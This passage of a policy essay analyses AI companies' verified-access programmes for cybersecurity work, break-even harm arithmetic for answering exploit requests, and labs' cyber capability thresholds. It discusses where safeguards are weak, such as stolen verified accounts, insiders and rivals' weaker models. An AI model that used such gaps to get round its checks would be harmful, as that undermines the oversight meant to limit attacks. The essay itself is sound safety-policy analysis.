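| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Checking reported flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, testing patches |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Businesses | Authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
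| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

OpenAI allows Daybreak users to work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not pass their access on to customers. Approved users have to switch the wider access on, and some requests are still refused. Under its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic asks individuals for government photo identification and sometimes a live selfie. Organisations that want Red Team Access also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their testing work. Some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier.

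According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk.

Under the break-even rule, verifying who is asking can make it worthwhile to answer some requests. Suppose 1,000 people ask for help with the browser flaw, and 20 of them are attackers. Verification accepts 700 of the 980 defenders and one attacker. Answering only these 701 people would give defenders $525,000 of benefit and add $200,000 of harm, for a net gain of $325,000. Answering all 1,000 would cause a net loss of about $3.3 million.

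The margin for error is small. If verification lets in three attackers instead of one, their share rises to 0.43%, which is above the break-even point, so the programme does more harm than good. Attackers could steal a verified account or already work for a verified company. Peter Williams of Trenchant, for example, might well have passed verification. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the checks won't prevent all misuse and presents them as an addition to the company's other safeguards.

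The 280 defenders who didn't apply for verification or couldn't pass it lose $210,000 in this example, and many of them would be independent researchers or staff of small firms. This is the strongest objection to these programmes. Neither company lets individuals apply for the tier meant for offensive work, and OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for users with only Blue access. So a lone researcher who wants to build a browser exploit to claim a reward from Google can't get help with that task through either programme.

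Anthropic has partly answered the objection. Defense Access includes its Mythos models and covers confirming a vulnerability, which is probably all that the browser user needs. The company aims to decide on applications in two days. A small testing firm without well-known credentials can get Red Team Access if it has been registered for at least a year, publishes information about its services, employs two certified testers and provides evidence of recent work. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes running into a block and, under an earlier version of the programme, getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering.

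The review for Red Team Access is meant to take two weeks but currently takes longer. A firm that applies on the day a patch is released would get its answer after most browsers had updated. Verification therefore helps defenders with a new flaw only if they sign up in advance, which is easier for a company with a compliance department.

### Four requests under the five policies

| Request | Answer whatever is public | Refuse by type of content | Restrict by age and exposure | Restrict by target | More help for verified users |
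|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a published advisory | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer | Answer everyone |
| Reproduce a flaw patched three days ago | Answer, because the flaw is public | Refuse | Refuse until most machines have updated | Answer if the test runs on the user's own machine | Answer verified users |
| Reproduce a two-year-old flaw with a public exploit | Answer | Refuse | Answer for a browser, perhaps not for slow devices | Answer if the test runs on the user's own machine | Answer verified users, and perhaps everyone |
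| Search the user's own code for new flaws | Refuse, because the flaws are not public | Answer, perhaps with a limit on difficulty | Unclear, because there is no patch | Answer if the code is the user's | Answer everyone, with the deepest searches for verified users |

Explaining an advisory adds almost no harm, so every policy correctly allows it. The policies differ most on the three-day-old flaw, where the break-even share of 0.37% supports helping verified users and refusing most others.

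For the two-year-old flaw, the remaining exposure depends on the product. It is almost zero in a browser, but about 15.6 fleet-days in devices with a 180-day half-life. With a public exploit available, the model might raise an attacker's chance of success by only one percentage point, which gives an *H* of $15,600 and a break-even share of 4.6%. The developer can be about twelve times more tolerant than with the new browser flaw, but some harm remains.

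Searching a user's own code for flaws has a large benefit because the user can fix whatever the model finds. But an attacker can paste in any open-source project and claim to own it. Anthropic's limit on difficulty is a reasonable compromise, since attackers can find a flaw without Claude if other widely available models can find it.

No single policy handles all four requests well, but a combination can:

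1. Explain public facts to everyone.
2. If the user wants a proof of concept or an exploit, search for a published one. If a working version exists, help, except where many slow devices are still exposed.
3. If there is no published version and the patch is recent for that product, help only verified users.
4. Let everyone search code for flaws that other available models can find, and let verified users search for harder ones.
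5. If an agent would act on a live system, check what the system is and whether the user has permission.

The companies' current policies are stricter than this for unverified users. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block exploit development however old the flaw is, and OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra would refuse to write proofs of concept. Adding a search for published exploits would let both companies relax these rules where the model adds little.

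### The laboratories' danger thresholds

The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which state how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum has collected the cyber thresholds of six of these developers. The last column shows whether each one names a baseline.

| Company | Cyber threshold, shortened | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Material help for a moderately skilled person to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
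| Anthropic | Significantly improves or automates sophisticated, destructive attacks | None in the threshold |
| Google | Enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None in the threshold |
| Meta | Finds and reliably exploits critical zero-days before defenders can find and patch them (one of three thresholds) | None in the threshold |
| Microsoft | "High" level: meaningful uplift for low-to-medium-skilled people in highly disruptive attacks | None in the threshold |
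| OpenAI | "High" level: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | None in the threshold |

Several companies count only "significant", "meaningful" or "material" uplift. The Forum points out that nobody has defined how much that is, so each company has to use its own judgment. Some of the wording may have changed, for example in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July.

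OpenAI and Google mention baselines elsewhere in their frameworks. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a type of risk only if the harm would be impossible with existing tools, such as those available in 2021. The framework's threshold for biological weapons explicitly compares a model with the tools of 2021, but its cyber thresholds do not. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. Google reasons that if those models are as capable as its own and have few safeguards, its release probably adds little risk.

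These correspond to uplift over no AI and uplift over the best available model. Anthropic's rule for Fable 5 also uses the best available model, and comes closer than any of the other companies' rules to defining a baseline for individual requests. Comparing with the best available model is the right way to decide what one model should refuse. But if every company relies on that comparison alone, each can point to the others' weak safeguards, which leads to the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline such as 2021 would guard against that.

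None of the thresholds treats embargoed information separately. Nearly all mention zero-days, but the browser flaw is no longer a zero-day on day three. OpenAI's "High" level is probably broad enough to cover the flaw. Meta's threshold has a time limit, but only for zero-days. According to Anthropic's explanation of the Fable 5 safeguards, they block automatic exploit generation because attackers can build exploits from patches. The block doesn't change with the age of the patch or with what the finder has withheld.

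### When to measure again

Anthropic's draft scale for rating ways around safeguards uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, to show how quickly a baseline can move. A model that could have found the flaw in December 2021 would have given attackers something new. Every scanner now detects it, so the same output adds nothing.

Google reassesses a model when a new version has meaningful new abilities that could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. That rule would miss a case like Log4Shell, where only circumstances outside the model changed. A developer should also remeasure when a rival releases a stronger model, especially an open-weight one, or when a new agent program makes existing models easier to use.

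The facts about a particular flaw can change within a day. If someone publishes an exploit, the search in the combined policy should detect it the same day, without a new trial. Any fixed waiting periods will need checking in January 2027, when Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines take effect. The inputs to the harm estimate change more slowly, so a yearly update using new data on patching and attacks is probably enough.

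The mix of users needs a separate check, particularly after a verification programme opens. In the example with 1,000 users, verification moves 700 defenders and one attacker out of the general group. Attackers then make up 19 of the remaining 299 users, or 6.4%, up from 2%. A request that was safe to answer for the whole group may no longer be safe to answer for the remaining users, even though the model and the flaw are the same.
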